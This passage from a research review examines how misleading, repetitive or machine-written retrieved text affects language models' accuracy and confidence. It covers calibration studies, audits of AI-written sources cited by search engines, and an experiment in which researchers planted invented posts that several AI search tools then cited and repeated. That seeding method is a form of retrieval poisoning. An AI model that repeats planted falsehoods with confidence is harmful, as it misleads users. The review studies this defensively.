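| Science and technology | 4 of 10 | −0.03 |
| Politics | 3 of 10 | −0.08 |

In politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without search (−0.005) but fell well behind with it (−0.484). Lee and colleagues suggest that public webpages contain more of the relevant information for some subjects than for others. They report no confidence intervals, and each subject had only 30 markets, so the small average losses in politics and science could be due to chance. The gains in macroeconomics and sports are harder to attribute to chance because all ten models improved, although they all forecast the same events.

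Changes in BSS are also hard to interpret because their size depends on the market's Brier score. An improvement of 0.02 in the model's Brier score raises its BSS by 0.1 if the market's score is 0.20, but by 1 if the market's score is 0.02. This may partly explain why search appeared to help most just before a market closed, when prices are usually close to the outcome. Gains in BSS ranged from 0.73 to 1.71 just before closing, compared with −0.08 to 0.21 just after opening.

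A better Brier score need not mean better calibration either. If the forecasts in each bin share the same probability, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - o_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(o_b - o)^2 \;+\; o(1-o)$$

Here *o_b* is the share of events in bin *b* that happened, and *o* is the share overall. The first part measures calibration error, the second measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, and the third depends only on the events. In Lee and colleagues' test, the third part was the same with and without search. Search must therefore have improved calibration, separation or both, but they do not report which. A model could have become more overconfident while its forecasts improved, if the gain in separation was larger than the loss in calibration.

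### When researchers supply the documents

In these experiments with web search, a poor result could come from the search or from the way the model used the pages. Ozaki and colleagues ruled out the search by choosing the documents themselves. They gave nine open models 2,206 multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA, first without documents, then with an explanation that supported the right answer, and then with three documents from unrelated questions.

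Confidence here means the token probability of the chosen option. Ozaki and colleagues report its average separately for right and wrong answers. Weighting the two by accuracy gives the mean confidence, shown below for four of the models when the documents came before the question:

| Model | No document: accuracy / confidence | Supporting document | Three unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60% / 63% | 90% / 81% | 46% / 66% |
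| Qwen2.5 14B | 49% / 61% | 89% / 81% | 47% / 59% |
| Phi-3.5 | 52% / 57% | 86% / 96% | 52% / 85% |
| Llama 2 70B | 38% / 40% | 73% / 50% | 32% / 39% |

With a supporting document, three of the four models became underconfident because their accuracy rose above their confidence. Llama 2 was almost perfectly calibrated without documents, but with a supporting document its confidence was 22 points too low. With unrelated documents, all four models were overconfident, and Phi-3.5's confidence rose from 57% to 85% with no gain in accuracy.

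Ozaki and colleagues write that supporting documents improved calibration for Phi and Qwen. Their figures show this for Qwen2.5 14B, but the supporting document increased calibration error for Phi-3.5 and Qwen2.5 72B, wherever in the prompt it appeared. A supporting document placed before the question reduced the error for four of the nine models and increased it for the other five.

The format of the prompt made a large difference. When Meditron, a medical model, received the supporting document together with two unrelated ones, it answered 54% of the questions correctly if the documents came before the question and 34% if they came after the answer choices. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 59% to 21% when it received the supporting document, wherever the document was placed. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the prompt probably disrupted the model's answers in some other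 way. Its calibration error still fell from 19.6 to about 11.5 points.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Xuan and colleagues measured confidence in wrong answers, Lee and colleagues measured forecasting skill, and Lacombe and colleagues measured agreement with experts, so their results can all be correct. The underconfidence in the medical study appeared in token probabilities, and the models' stated confidence on the same questions might have been higher.

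Results also depend on how well calibrated a model is before it searches. Kale's four models had an ECE between 0.08 and 0.14 without search, which left little room for improvement. But *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found an ECE of 0.618 when a model estimated whether it could answer PopQA questions without retrieval. Search could easily reduce that error just by making more answers correct.

Difficulty affects calibration because stated confidence often falls too little as questions get harder. Xuan and colleagues' model, trained to use code, had an ECE of 0.151 on MATH-500, where it answered 77% of the problems correctly, and about 0.69 on the harder AIME competition problems, where it answered fewer than 20% correctly. Feedback from the same code tool did not prevent severe overconfidence on the harder problems. BrowseComp is also hard in this way, since a model can search for a long time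 and still be wrong most of the time. Search is more likely to improve calibration on questions that a page or two can answer.

There is little evidence on the newest models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser would. Its headline results compare models and do not isolate the effect of search. Lee and colleagues included two models they list as 2026 releases, Kimi K2.5 and Trinity Large. Search improved both models' forecasts overall and in sports and macroeconomics, but worsened them in science and technology and in financial markets. In politics, it worsened Kimi K2.5's forecasts and improved Trinity Large's. The mixed pattern therefore does not seem confined to older models.

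The quality of the retrieved text may matter most for calibration. Xuan and colleagues ran the same search-trained models on the same 1,000 factual questions, once with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and once with live web search. With live search, which supplied better documents, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 35% to 76%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.61 to about 0.21. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 42% to 85%, and its ECE fell from 0.29 to about 0.14.

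The two models differed in how much their confidence changed between the two tools. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE. By this estimate, Qwen2.5-3B's mean confidence was about 96% with the old Wikipedia and 97% with live search, even though about two-thirds of its answers with the old Wikipedia were wrong. Qwen3-4B's mean confidence was about 99% with live search and fell to about 71% with the old Wikipedia, which was still too high for its accuracy.

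The formula for a changing mix of sources assumes that a model gives the same confidence whatever kind of source it uses. This holds well for Qwen2.5-3B but only partly for Qwen3-4B. But the old Wikipedia probably failed mainly because it lacked the answer, and a false page that answers the question directly gives a model much less reason to lower its confidence.

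## Experiments on confidence when the retrieved text is misleading or machine-written

A passage with a false answer harms calibration more than a passage with no answer. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write passages of both kinds and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, which answered questions and stated its confidence from 0% to 100%. The questions came from Natural Questions; HotpotQA and Bamboogle, which require combining several facts; and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no answers. When no passage contained an answer, the ECE averaged 0.26 for passages on the topic and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. When the passages supported a wrong answer, it averaged 0.78. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, the model's mean confidence was at least 78%, and at most 22% of its answers were right.

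Gemini wrote the passages in every case, so machine authorship cannot explain the difference. With the false passages, the AUROC also fell to 0.42, below chance. The few right answers tended to receive lower confidence than the wrong ones, probably because the model had to contradict its context to give them.

Liu and colleagues stress that their four small open models had an average ECE above 0.4 when searching ordinary Wikipedia text. In their comparison, however, ECE was higher without retrieval (0.54 to 0.68) than with it (0.42 to 0.55), so retrieval did not harm calibration overall.

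### Contradictory and irrelevant passages

A real context often mixes useful and misleading text. Liu and colleagues therefore gave two models one passage with the right answer, either alone or with two of Gemini's passages. The table averages over the four question sets and over the position of the right passage:

| Context | Llama 3.1 8B: ECE | AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B: ECE | AUROC |
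|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right passage alone | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Plus two on the topic, without the answer | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| Plus two irrelevant | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| Plus two that contradict it | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Contradictory and irrelevant passages affected confidence differently. When passages contradicted each other, the models were about as confident as with the right passage alone, so most of the rise in ECE must come from lower accuracy. Recalibration could do little to correct the models' failure to become less confident, because their AUROC was about 0.5.

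Irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence. The effect on the ECE was much smaller, about 7 points for Llama and 1 point for the DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek figure is within the margin of error that Liu and colleagues give for a single question set.

The ECE under contradiction was highest on StrategyQA, at 0.58 for Llama and 0.63 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.48 and 0.51 on Natural Questions. StrategyQA questions are yes-or-no, so two passages that contradict the right answer must agree with each other, whereas on an open question they can give different wrong answers. The pattern fits the finding by Schuster and colleagues that repetition influences models. But yes-or-no questions differ from open ones in other ways, and Liu and colleagues did not vary the agreement between the false passages.

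### Training a model to discount conflicting passages

Liu and colleagues then trained the models to follow three rules. If the passages contradict each other, the model should answer from its own knowledge, with the confidence it would have had without them. Irrelevant passages should not change the answer or the confidence. If no passage helps, the model should again rely on its own knowledge.

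Each model generated its own training data by writing 16 responses to each HotpotQA question, which came with three passages. In each response, it classified the passages, judged whether they agreed, and gave an answer and a confidence. The researchers discarded responses that misjudged the passages or did not apply the rules, then kept the remaining response with the lowest Brier score for each question. This left 1,945 of each model's 96,000 responses, and they fine-tuned the model on those.

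| Model | ECE before | With the rules in the prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Training cut the average ECE by 10.9 points, and the prompt alone cut it by about half as much. Fine-tuning on the same answers and confidence values, but without the reasoning about passages, did not reduce ECE on average. This suggests that the models needed to learn how to assess their sources as well as which confidence values to give.

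The gain was 8.0 points when the models received five passages instead of three. With passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the gain was 14.6 points for BM25 and 19.1 for Contriever, a dense retriever. The method therefore also works on passages other than the synthetic ones used in training. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points for three models and fell by about 5 for Llama.

Training can improve a model's confidence but also lead it to discard a right answer along with false ones, as one example shows. The question was which planet an alien in *The Simpsons* comes from. One passage gave the right answer, Rigel VII, and two others named different planets. Before training, Llama chose one of the wrong planets with 80% confidence. After training, it detected the conflict, ignored all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime", which appeared in none of them, with 10% confidence.

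The first rule also works only when the passages visibly conflict. The instructions tell the model to rely on a passage if it is the only one that answers the question, and to use what the passages agree on if there are several. The model would therefore be told to rely on a single false page, or on five pages that share one error. The training data always included the right passage whenever it included a false one, so the models were not trained on the situation that produced the ECE of 0.78.

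### How sure the wrong answers sound

Readers often have only an answer's wording, rather than a numerical score, to judge how confident a model is. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how certain the wording sounded in answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B to 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and Llama answered 49. The main analysis covers only these correctly answered questions, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain a wrong answer after retrieval.

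Each question came with three passages. The accurate ones were excerpts from Wikipedia, which a BM25 search found using the question and its correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false ones, with instructions to contradict the correct answer subtly and to sound confident and informative. The table shows how many of the questions each model still answered correctly:

| Passages | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
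|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 62% | 58% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 58% | 52% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 54% | 42% |
| Three false | 43% | 44% |

Much of the loss in accuracy occurred before any false passage appeared. With Wikipedia alone, GPT-4o got 28 of its 74 questions wrong. With three false passages, it got 42 wrong, a net increase of 14. Yigit-Sert did not check each Wikipedia excerpt by hand and suggests that some were incomplete.

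To measure confidence, Yigit-Sert read each response and scored its wording as 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive). "Confidence inflation" is the average score of the wrong answers in one condition minus the average score of the wrong answers with Wikipedia alone:

$$CI_c = \overline{\text{conf}}(\text{wrong answers in } c) - \overline{\text{conf}}(\text{wrong answers with Wikipedia})$$

With one false passage, it was 1.17 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. With three, it was about 1.6 for both.

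Because the scale ends at 2, a rise of 1.6 means that the wrong answers with Wikipedia averaged at most 0.4, so most of them were hedged. Many may have been statements that the passages did not settle the question, which the scoring counted as wrong because they did not give the correct fact. With false passages, the models made assertions instead. For example, one model correctly answered without documents that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but answered 97 billion when given false passages.

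The two averages also cover different sets of questions, since each condition produced its own wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same wrong answers across conditions. The instruction to answer in one sentence if possible may have made the responses sound more definite. Yigit-Sert also does not report labels from a second person. The most important limitation is that the measure leaves out right answers. If their wording also became more assertive, confidence might still have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The experiment shows that false passages can turn hedged failures into assertive ones, but it does not estimate calibration error.

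### Repeating the false claim or declining to answer

A model can also avoid a confident mistake by declining to answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested how often this happens when the retrieved text contains altered facts. The system was a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B with three passages per question, mostly from a fact-checking dataset. Simple rules changed a name or number in a passage or inserted a negation. For example, an altered passage could place the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and to say "Not enough information" if they were insufficient.

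| Altered passages | Answers compared | Right answers lost | Answers that contain the altered claim | Answers that decline to commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The third column counts only questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passages. Losses include cases in which the model declined to answer, so a loss of 72% does not mean that the model asserted a falsehood 72% of the time. With three altered passages, it declined far more often than it repeated the altered claim. But declining did not always mean rejecting the claim, since in 57.6% of the answers that contained an altered claim, the model also declined to commit, for example by quoting the false value and then calling the context insufficient.

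The rows also contain different questions, because each rule could alter only passages that contained a suitable name, number or verb. The test used 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for the last loss rate runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. Fasolino withdrew several claims from an earlier version after finding altered passages in its baseline, which was meant to have none.

The instruction not to use its own knowledge explains much of the model's refusal. When Fasolino supplied three true but irrelevant passages, the model declined all 147 times. Without passages, and allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly, more than the 77.6% it achieved with the unaltered passages. Yigit-Sert instead instructed the models to choose the most reliable information when passages conflicted, and gave them no standard way to decline.

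Crude edits may also have made refusal more likely, because some left a passage contradicting itself, as in a reference to "Madrid, Germany". A language model could write a false account without such clues. So whether a failing model fabricates or declines depends on its instructions and on how coherent the false text is. Refusals also complicate calibration scores. If a system declines its hardest questions and the ECE covers only the rest, the ECE can improve without the system answering more questions correctly.

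### Synthetic and false

The evidence is strongest for false synthetic passages. Liu and colleagues measured stated confidence directly and found severe overconfidence, and Yigit-Sert found more assertive wording in wrong answers. The models tested were small, except for GPT-4o, which is now old.

Neither experiment included a false passage written by a person. In Yigit-Sert's test, the accurate passages came from Wikipedia and the false ones from Llama, so accuracy and authorship changed together. The false passages also addressed the question directly, while the Wikipedia excerpts may not have. The effect of false human-written text therefore has to be inferred from these results. It is plausibly about the same, because Fasolino's altered passages, which kept most of their original wording, also led the model to give many fewer correct answers.

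### Synthetic and true

For accurate synthetic pages, researchers have measured accuracy but hardly ever confidence. When a model paraphrased all the pages in the experiment on content representations by Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, accuracy changed by less than one point. A second experiment from the same group, *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026), used 1,900 questions about fictional events, so that the models could not answer from parametric knowledge. Each document was one from which GPT-4o had been able to find the answer on its own. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the paraphrases. The share of correct answers was:

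| Documents in the context | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One original | 72.6% | 68.9% |
| One paraphrase | 66.9% | 66.7% |
| Five copies of the original | 72.1% | 68.2% |
| Five paraphrases of the original | 71.6% | 67.7% |
| Five documents of different genres | 87.8% | 80.1% |

Llama's accuracy fell by nearly six points with a single paraphrase, but using five paraphrases recovered most of that loss. Each paraphrase may have lost or blurred some details that another kept. Even a rewrite meant to preserve all the information can therefore lower accuracy, and calibration worsens unless confidence falls too.

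The closest evidence on how accurate machine-written pages affect confidence comes from Gemini's passages that did not contradict the right answer. These passages were irrelevant to the question and raised the models' confidence but not their accuracy, whereas an accurate page that answers the question would raise both. In the medical experiment by Ozaki and colleagues, supporting documents left several models underconfident when measured by token probabilities. Accurate machine-written pages could therefore shift calibration in either direction, and no result here shows that machine authorship by itself affects it.

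### Synthetic and merely repetitive

Copies and paraphrases did not help the models in the table, but documents of different genres did. Llama gained 15 points from five such documents, and it still gained 23 points on a smaller set from which Ross and colleagues had removed documents that stated the answer verbatim or nearly verbatim. The documents all described the same fictional event, so they were not independent investigations. They probably gave the model several chances to interpret one account.

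Reading several versions of one source can make a model more likely to have understood it correctly, but does not make the source more likely to be right. In the fictional dataset, the source is right by definition, so the model can only be wrong about it by misreading it. On the web, a model that became more confident after reading five versions of one report would also need to allow for the chance that the report was wrong.

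Ross and colleagues did not report confidence. The closest measurement comes from Schuster and colleagues, who shifted token probability by 30 to 34 points by repeating a table when another source disagreed. Together with the flat accuracy, this suggests that repetitive synthetic pages make models overconfident. That is only an inference, because the two results come from different tasks and no experiment here measured both accuracy and stated confidence as copies accumulated.

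A system can become more overconfident while its accuracy stays the same. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, the share of correct answers stayed close to 70% as optimised synthetic pages filled the search results. If a system's accuracy stayed at 70% but its confidence rose from 72% to 87% because its sources increasingly agreed, its overconfidence would grow from 2 to 17 points, and an evaluation of accuracy alone would not detect the change.

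### When confidence comes from agreement

Agreement between repeated answers can be a useful measure of confidence when sources conflict. On the mixed passages used by Liu and colleagues, the two DeepSeek models had an ECE of 0.19 and 0.17 when confidence was the share of runs that gave the same answer, compared with 0.41 and 0.44 for their stated confidence. For Qwen2.5, agreement did worse than stated confidence. Agreement can work because contradictory passages sometimes lead runs to different answers, but this variation disappears if all the passages derive from one answer.

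In one of Druck and Smith's simulations, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% at the start to 89% by the end. The self-authored articles added no outside evidence.

Druck and Smith did not calculate a confidence score, but their figures imply a range for one. Suppose the answers fall into groups that say the same thing, and *p_j* is the share in group *j*. The probability *q* that two random answers match is then the sum of the squared shares, and the share of the largest group must lie between *q* and its square root:

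$$q = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad q \le \max_j p_j \le \sqrt{q}$$

A system that used the largest share as its confidence would have reported, on average, 22% to 47% at the start and 89% to 94% at the end. These figures are inferred, since nobody computed such a score in the experiment. The questions were open-ended and mostly had no single right answer, so the increase cannot strictly be called overconfidence. On a factual question, the same process would produce overconfidence unless accuracy rose by a similar amount, and there is little reason to expect that when the articles contain no new evidence.

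### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured ECE or Brier score while varying the synthetic share of a searchable corpus, and there may be no published experiment that does. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) comes close, but it varied the synthetic share of the medical text used to train models, not of the documents they retrieved. After four generations of training on only synthetic text, the models had an average perplexity of 1.08 on their own output and 211.5 on real clinical text. When half the training data was real, the figures were 1.09 and 6.81. The models predicted their own text much better than real text, but perplexity does not measure how often their answers were right at a given confidence.

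A direct test could use fictional events, as Ross and colleagues did, so that the model could not answer from parametric knowledge. For each event, researchers would prepare short reports, each with a known chance of being right. A person and a language model would then each write a page from the same report, with the same facts, length and order. Checkers would confirm that both pages contained the same answer. These controls would remove the difference in directness between human and machine text that makes several existing results hard to interpret.

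The researchers would then vary three things separately:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Author | A person, the answering model, or a different model |
| Reliability of the reports | For example, right 70% or 90% of the time |
| Independence | Five pages from five reports, or five pages from one |

If questions are yes-or-no and reports are right 70% of the time, five agreeing pages justify 98.6% confidence when they are independent and 70% when they all come from one report. The test should state where each page came from in some contexts and omit it in others. A model could in principle reach these values when the origins are stated, but otherwise the best it can do is base its confidence on how often pages in the test are copied. Comparing the two conditions would show whether a model ignores information about copying or lacks it.

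Each combination would appear in corpora with synthetic shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. In the first set of corpora, human and synthetic pages would be equally reliable and equally independent, so any change in calibration would come from authorship or wording. In the second, synthetic pages would be less reliable, and the formula for a changing mix would be used to predict how much overconfidence rises with the synthetic share. A smaller rise than predicted would mean that the model partly adjusts to its sources. In the third, all pages would be equally reliable, but the synthetic pages would draw on the same reports, which would isolate the effect of repetition.

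The researchers should run every test twice, once with a fixed set of pages in the context and once with a retriever that selects them. Otherwise, the retriever's source bias could be mistaken for the model's failure to judge the evidence. For each answer, they would record the model's stated probability, the token probability where available, the agreement across ten runs, the hedging in the text and any refusal. They would report accuracy, mean confidence, ECE, Brier score and AUROC separately for answers based on human-written pages and those based on machine-written pages.

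The test would need to be larger than most of those above. If about half the answers are right, detecting a 5-point difference in overconfidence between two separate groups of questions takes roughly 1,600 questions per group, at the 5% significance level with 80% power. Using the same questions in every condition would reduce that number. Tests as small as Yigit-Sert's (100 questions) and Fasolino's (37) could detect only much larger effects.

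## Audits of deployed AI search: how much cited material is machine-written

Researchers can choose the synthetic share of a laboratory corpus, but to measure the share in commercial products they have to audit them from outside. They submit questions, collect the pages that the answers cite, and run each page's text through an AI-text detector, a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote it. The results depend heavily on the questions. For ChatGPT alone, 2026 estimates range from 7% to 43%.

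### Four engines and 712 questions

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. Users of other AI systems had written the questions, 175 on politics, 257 on health and 280 on the environment. One user asked whether children should get their second measles vaccination early during an outbreak.

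The answers cited 26,266 different pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract the text of 19,154 of them, or 73%. The others included PDFs, videos, images and pages that no longer existed. Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled 2,916 of the readable pages "highly likely" AI and another 140 "likely" AI, or 16% in total. The researchers left out a further 283 pages that Pangram labelled "possibly" AI.

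Their figures for the individual engines have a different denominator. They divide the flagged pages by all the pages an engine cited, including those that nobody could check, so they are too low to compare with the 16%. Three of the four published percentages also differ slightly from what the counts give:

| Engine | Pages cited | Flagged as AI | Published share | Share from the counts | Share of readable pages (estimate) |
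|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 1,614 | 27.8% | 26.9% | 37% |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 782 | 14.7% | 15.1% | 21% |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 472 | 9.4% | 8.4% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 765 | 7.3% | 7.3% | 10% |

The last column assumes that 73% of each engine's pages were readable, because Allaham and Diakopoulos do not give a separate figure for each engine. Copilot's share is more than three times ChatGPT's, whichever of these bases is used.

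The engines probably differ because they cite different kinds of site. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 pages from Wikipedia, the most cited site, and 44 of 1,078 from PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers. But on 22 of the 35 sites with the most flagged pages, it flagged every page it could read. Many of these 22 are little-known sites about health or the environment, and the engines cited most of them only a dozen or two dozen times. Copilot relied least on frequently cited sites, with its 25 most-cited domains supplying 16% of its citations, compared with 28% to 32% for the other three engines.

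In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, answers about health had the highest share of AI-written sources. They write that answers about the environment had the highest proportion, but those answers had the largest number of AI-written pages, not the largest share. Their shares also count a page flagged as AI-written once for every engine that cited it, but only once in the total. Counting pages the same way in both gives 15.8% for health, 12.8% for the environment and 10.5% for politics.

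### What the detector misses

Before the audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 texts written by three recent models. Both classified all 400 correctly.

Real webpages were much harder to classify. The researchers took 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-written news. Pangram labelled 58 articles as AI, 17 as mixed and 30 as human. The researchers then counted each mixed article as AI or human, whichever had the higher score. This brought the AI total to 72, so Pangram missed 33 articles, or 31%. GPTZero missed 32. The detectors disagreed about 19 articles, so their misses only partly overlapped. Nobody has confirmed that a model wrote all 105 articles, and some of the apparent misses may be correct labels.

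If a detector misses a share *m* of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a share *f* of human ones, the true share *π* follows from the share it flags:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

Assuming a miss rate of 31% and no false positives, the 16% becomes about 23%. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts, so its false-positive rate on similar texts is unlikely to exceed 1.5%, and even at that rate the estimate would be 21.5%.

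The miss rate is less certain. The audit excluded pages labelled "possibly" AI, but the check on the 105 articles counted most mixed ones as AI. If all 17 mixed articles had been labelled "possibly" AI, the audit's rule would have missed 45% of the articles, and the corrected share would be 29%. The articles also came from news, lifestyle, entertainment and technology sites, and the detector may do better or worse on medical pages. The 16% is best read as a lower estimate, and the true share could well be in the twenties.

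Allaham and Diakopoulos also checked 200 flagged pages by hand for a statement that the publisher had used AI, and found none. In Abolghasemi's tests, labeling a passage's author as human or machine changed which passages a model cited, but a model would seldom find such a label on the open web.

### Why the counts for ChatGPT differ

Druck and Smith, who simulated what happens when models retrieve their own articles, also classified the real pages that ChatGPT had cited for their questions. They classified 38.9% as AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, both more than five times the 7.3% that Allaham and Diakopoulos report for the same product. The confidence intervals are only about one point either way, so chance does not explain the gap.

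The denominator explains a little of the difference, since 7.3% of all cited pages is roughly 10% of the readable ones. The choice of detector probably explains less, since GPTZero, which Druck and Smith used, found 73 of the 105 presumed AI articles and Pangram found 72.

Druck and Smith also counted a page as AI-written if GPTZero labelled it "mixed". If Allaham and Diakopoulos had included their "possibly" AI pages, their overall share would have risen only from 16.0% to 17.4%. Mixed pages could have raised Druck and Smith's share by more, but they do not report how many pages had that label. A company that edits a model's draft of a product page would produce mixed text.

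The share of cited material found to be machine-written seems to depend most on the questions asked. Druck and Smith asked ChatGPT 1,002 questions, of which 843 were requests for comparisons, for example of products or businesses, and the rest were requests for advice or explanations.

| Questions | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Advice and explanations | 20.6% | 27.5% |
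| All | 38.9% | 42.7% |

Comparison questions had about twice the share of AI-written sources in January. Companies have a commercial reason to publish pages that answer these questions, and a model can write them cheaply. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, 8.6% of all pages that ChatGPT cited on the environment were AI-written, compared with 6.4% on health and 4.7% on politics. Governments, universities and journals publish a great deal on these subjects.

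The AI-written share of cited pages rose by 3.8 points overall between January and June, which understates the change, because it rose by 4.7 points for comparisons and 6.9 points for advice and explanations. The percentages imply that pages cited for advice and explanations, which are less often AI-written, grew from about 11% to about 17% of all cited pages. With January's mix of pages, the overall AI-written share in June would have been nearly 44%.

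No one has yet asked ChatGPT both sets of questions in the same week and run both detectors on the results, which would show how much each difference contributes. For now, someone who asks ChatGPT for the best headphones should expect far more machine-written sources than someone who asks about a tariff.

### Citations compared with the web as a whole

If AI search engines cited AI-written pages more often than such pages occur on the web, that might indicate source bias. But the web's share is hard to measure. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of the web between January 2021 and July 2026. In the last snapshot, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimated nearly 25% for August 2026, so the sampling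 and detection method can evidently more than double the result.

Page age makes an even larger difference. In the July snapshot, the share was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, only 10% to 15% of webpages carry a date that a program can read, and these may not be typical of new pages. In the first half of 2026, the share was about 9% on .com sites, 4.6% on .org sites and around 1% on .edu and .gov sites.

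This analysis used an open version of Pangram, a detector that scores each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). It counted pages that scored 0.2 or more as AI-written, so the 10% includes human text with substantial AI editing. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, most of which are probably false positives.

Pew Research Center, which published the analysis, also ran 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The two versions agreed on 96% of them, but because most pages are human-written, two detectors can agree on nearly all of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If both versions flagged about the same number of pages, these figures imply that they agreed on slightly under half of the pages that either one flagged. Their estimates of the share of machine-written pages were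 still fairly close because many of the disagreements cancelled out. Detectors are therefore much better for estimating a share than for judging a single source, and a search engine that excluded every flagged page would also exclude some human-written ones.

The audits can't establish source bias in deployed engines because the baseline share of machine-written pages could be anywhere between 10% and 35%. The 16% in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit is above the share for all pages but below the share for recent dated ones. Druck and Smith's 43% is above both, but pages that rank current products are mostly new and mostly commercial, and there may be few human-written alternatives. A fair comparison would need the list of pages the engine could have cited for each question, which companies do not publish.

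### Invented claims in live search

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested what AI search tools do with false AI-written pages, which counting AI-written pages does not show. They used a concept that did not exist, the "Cactus Gravity Protocol". The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, drafted posts about it with ChatGPT, edited them by hand and published them on public websites in April 2026. The posts contained invented names, phrases and numbers that the researchers could recognise in an answer. Before publication, none of the ten tools tested gave a substantive answer about the concept.

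For the next seven days, the team put the same five questions about it to every tool each day. Eight of the ten tools cited a post within the week. The table covers the answers from the day on which each of them first did so:

| Tool | Answers | Cited a post | Repeated an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao | 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Grok | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Doubao | 35 | 86% | 66% |
| Kimi | 20 | 65% | 50% |
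| Wenxin | 25 | 64% | 48% |
| Google AI | 33 | 45% | 6% |
| Perplexity | 35 | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 35% | 10% |

These rates exclude the days before a tool found the posts and the two tools that never cited them, DeepSeek and Qwen. The ten tools gave at most 350 answers about the concept during the week. Of those, 129 cited a post and at least 66 repeated an invented detail, so the rates for the whole week were at least 37% and 19%.

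Perplexity cited the posts in 13 answers without repeating any of the details, while Doubao repeated the details in two-thirds of its answers. A citation is therefore a poor guide to how much of a page's content appears in the answer. Repeating the details also does not show that a tool endorsed the concept. An answer that mentioned an invented number only to say that no other source confirmed it would still count as repeating it, and Liu, Hong and colleagues state that they did not measure persuasion.

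The posts had much less effect on the other two topics, an invented keyboard and whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Only three tools cited the posts on each topic, in 31 answers about the keyboard and 16 about programmers. Over all three topics, 176 of 1,004 answers (17.5%) cited a post and 75 (7.5%) repeated an invented detail. Competing pages may explain the weaker effect on the programmer question, but they cannot explain it for the keyboard, which nobody else had written about by name. The trade publication Search Engine Journal notes in its account of the study that the topics differed in several ways at once, and that "Google AI" does not identify which Google product the team tested.

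This experiment comes closer than the prevalence audits to showing cause and effect, because the researchers knew when the pages appeared and how the tools had answered before then. It had no matching human-written posts, so it does not show whether machine authorship helped.

### A search update that never happened

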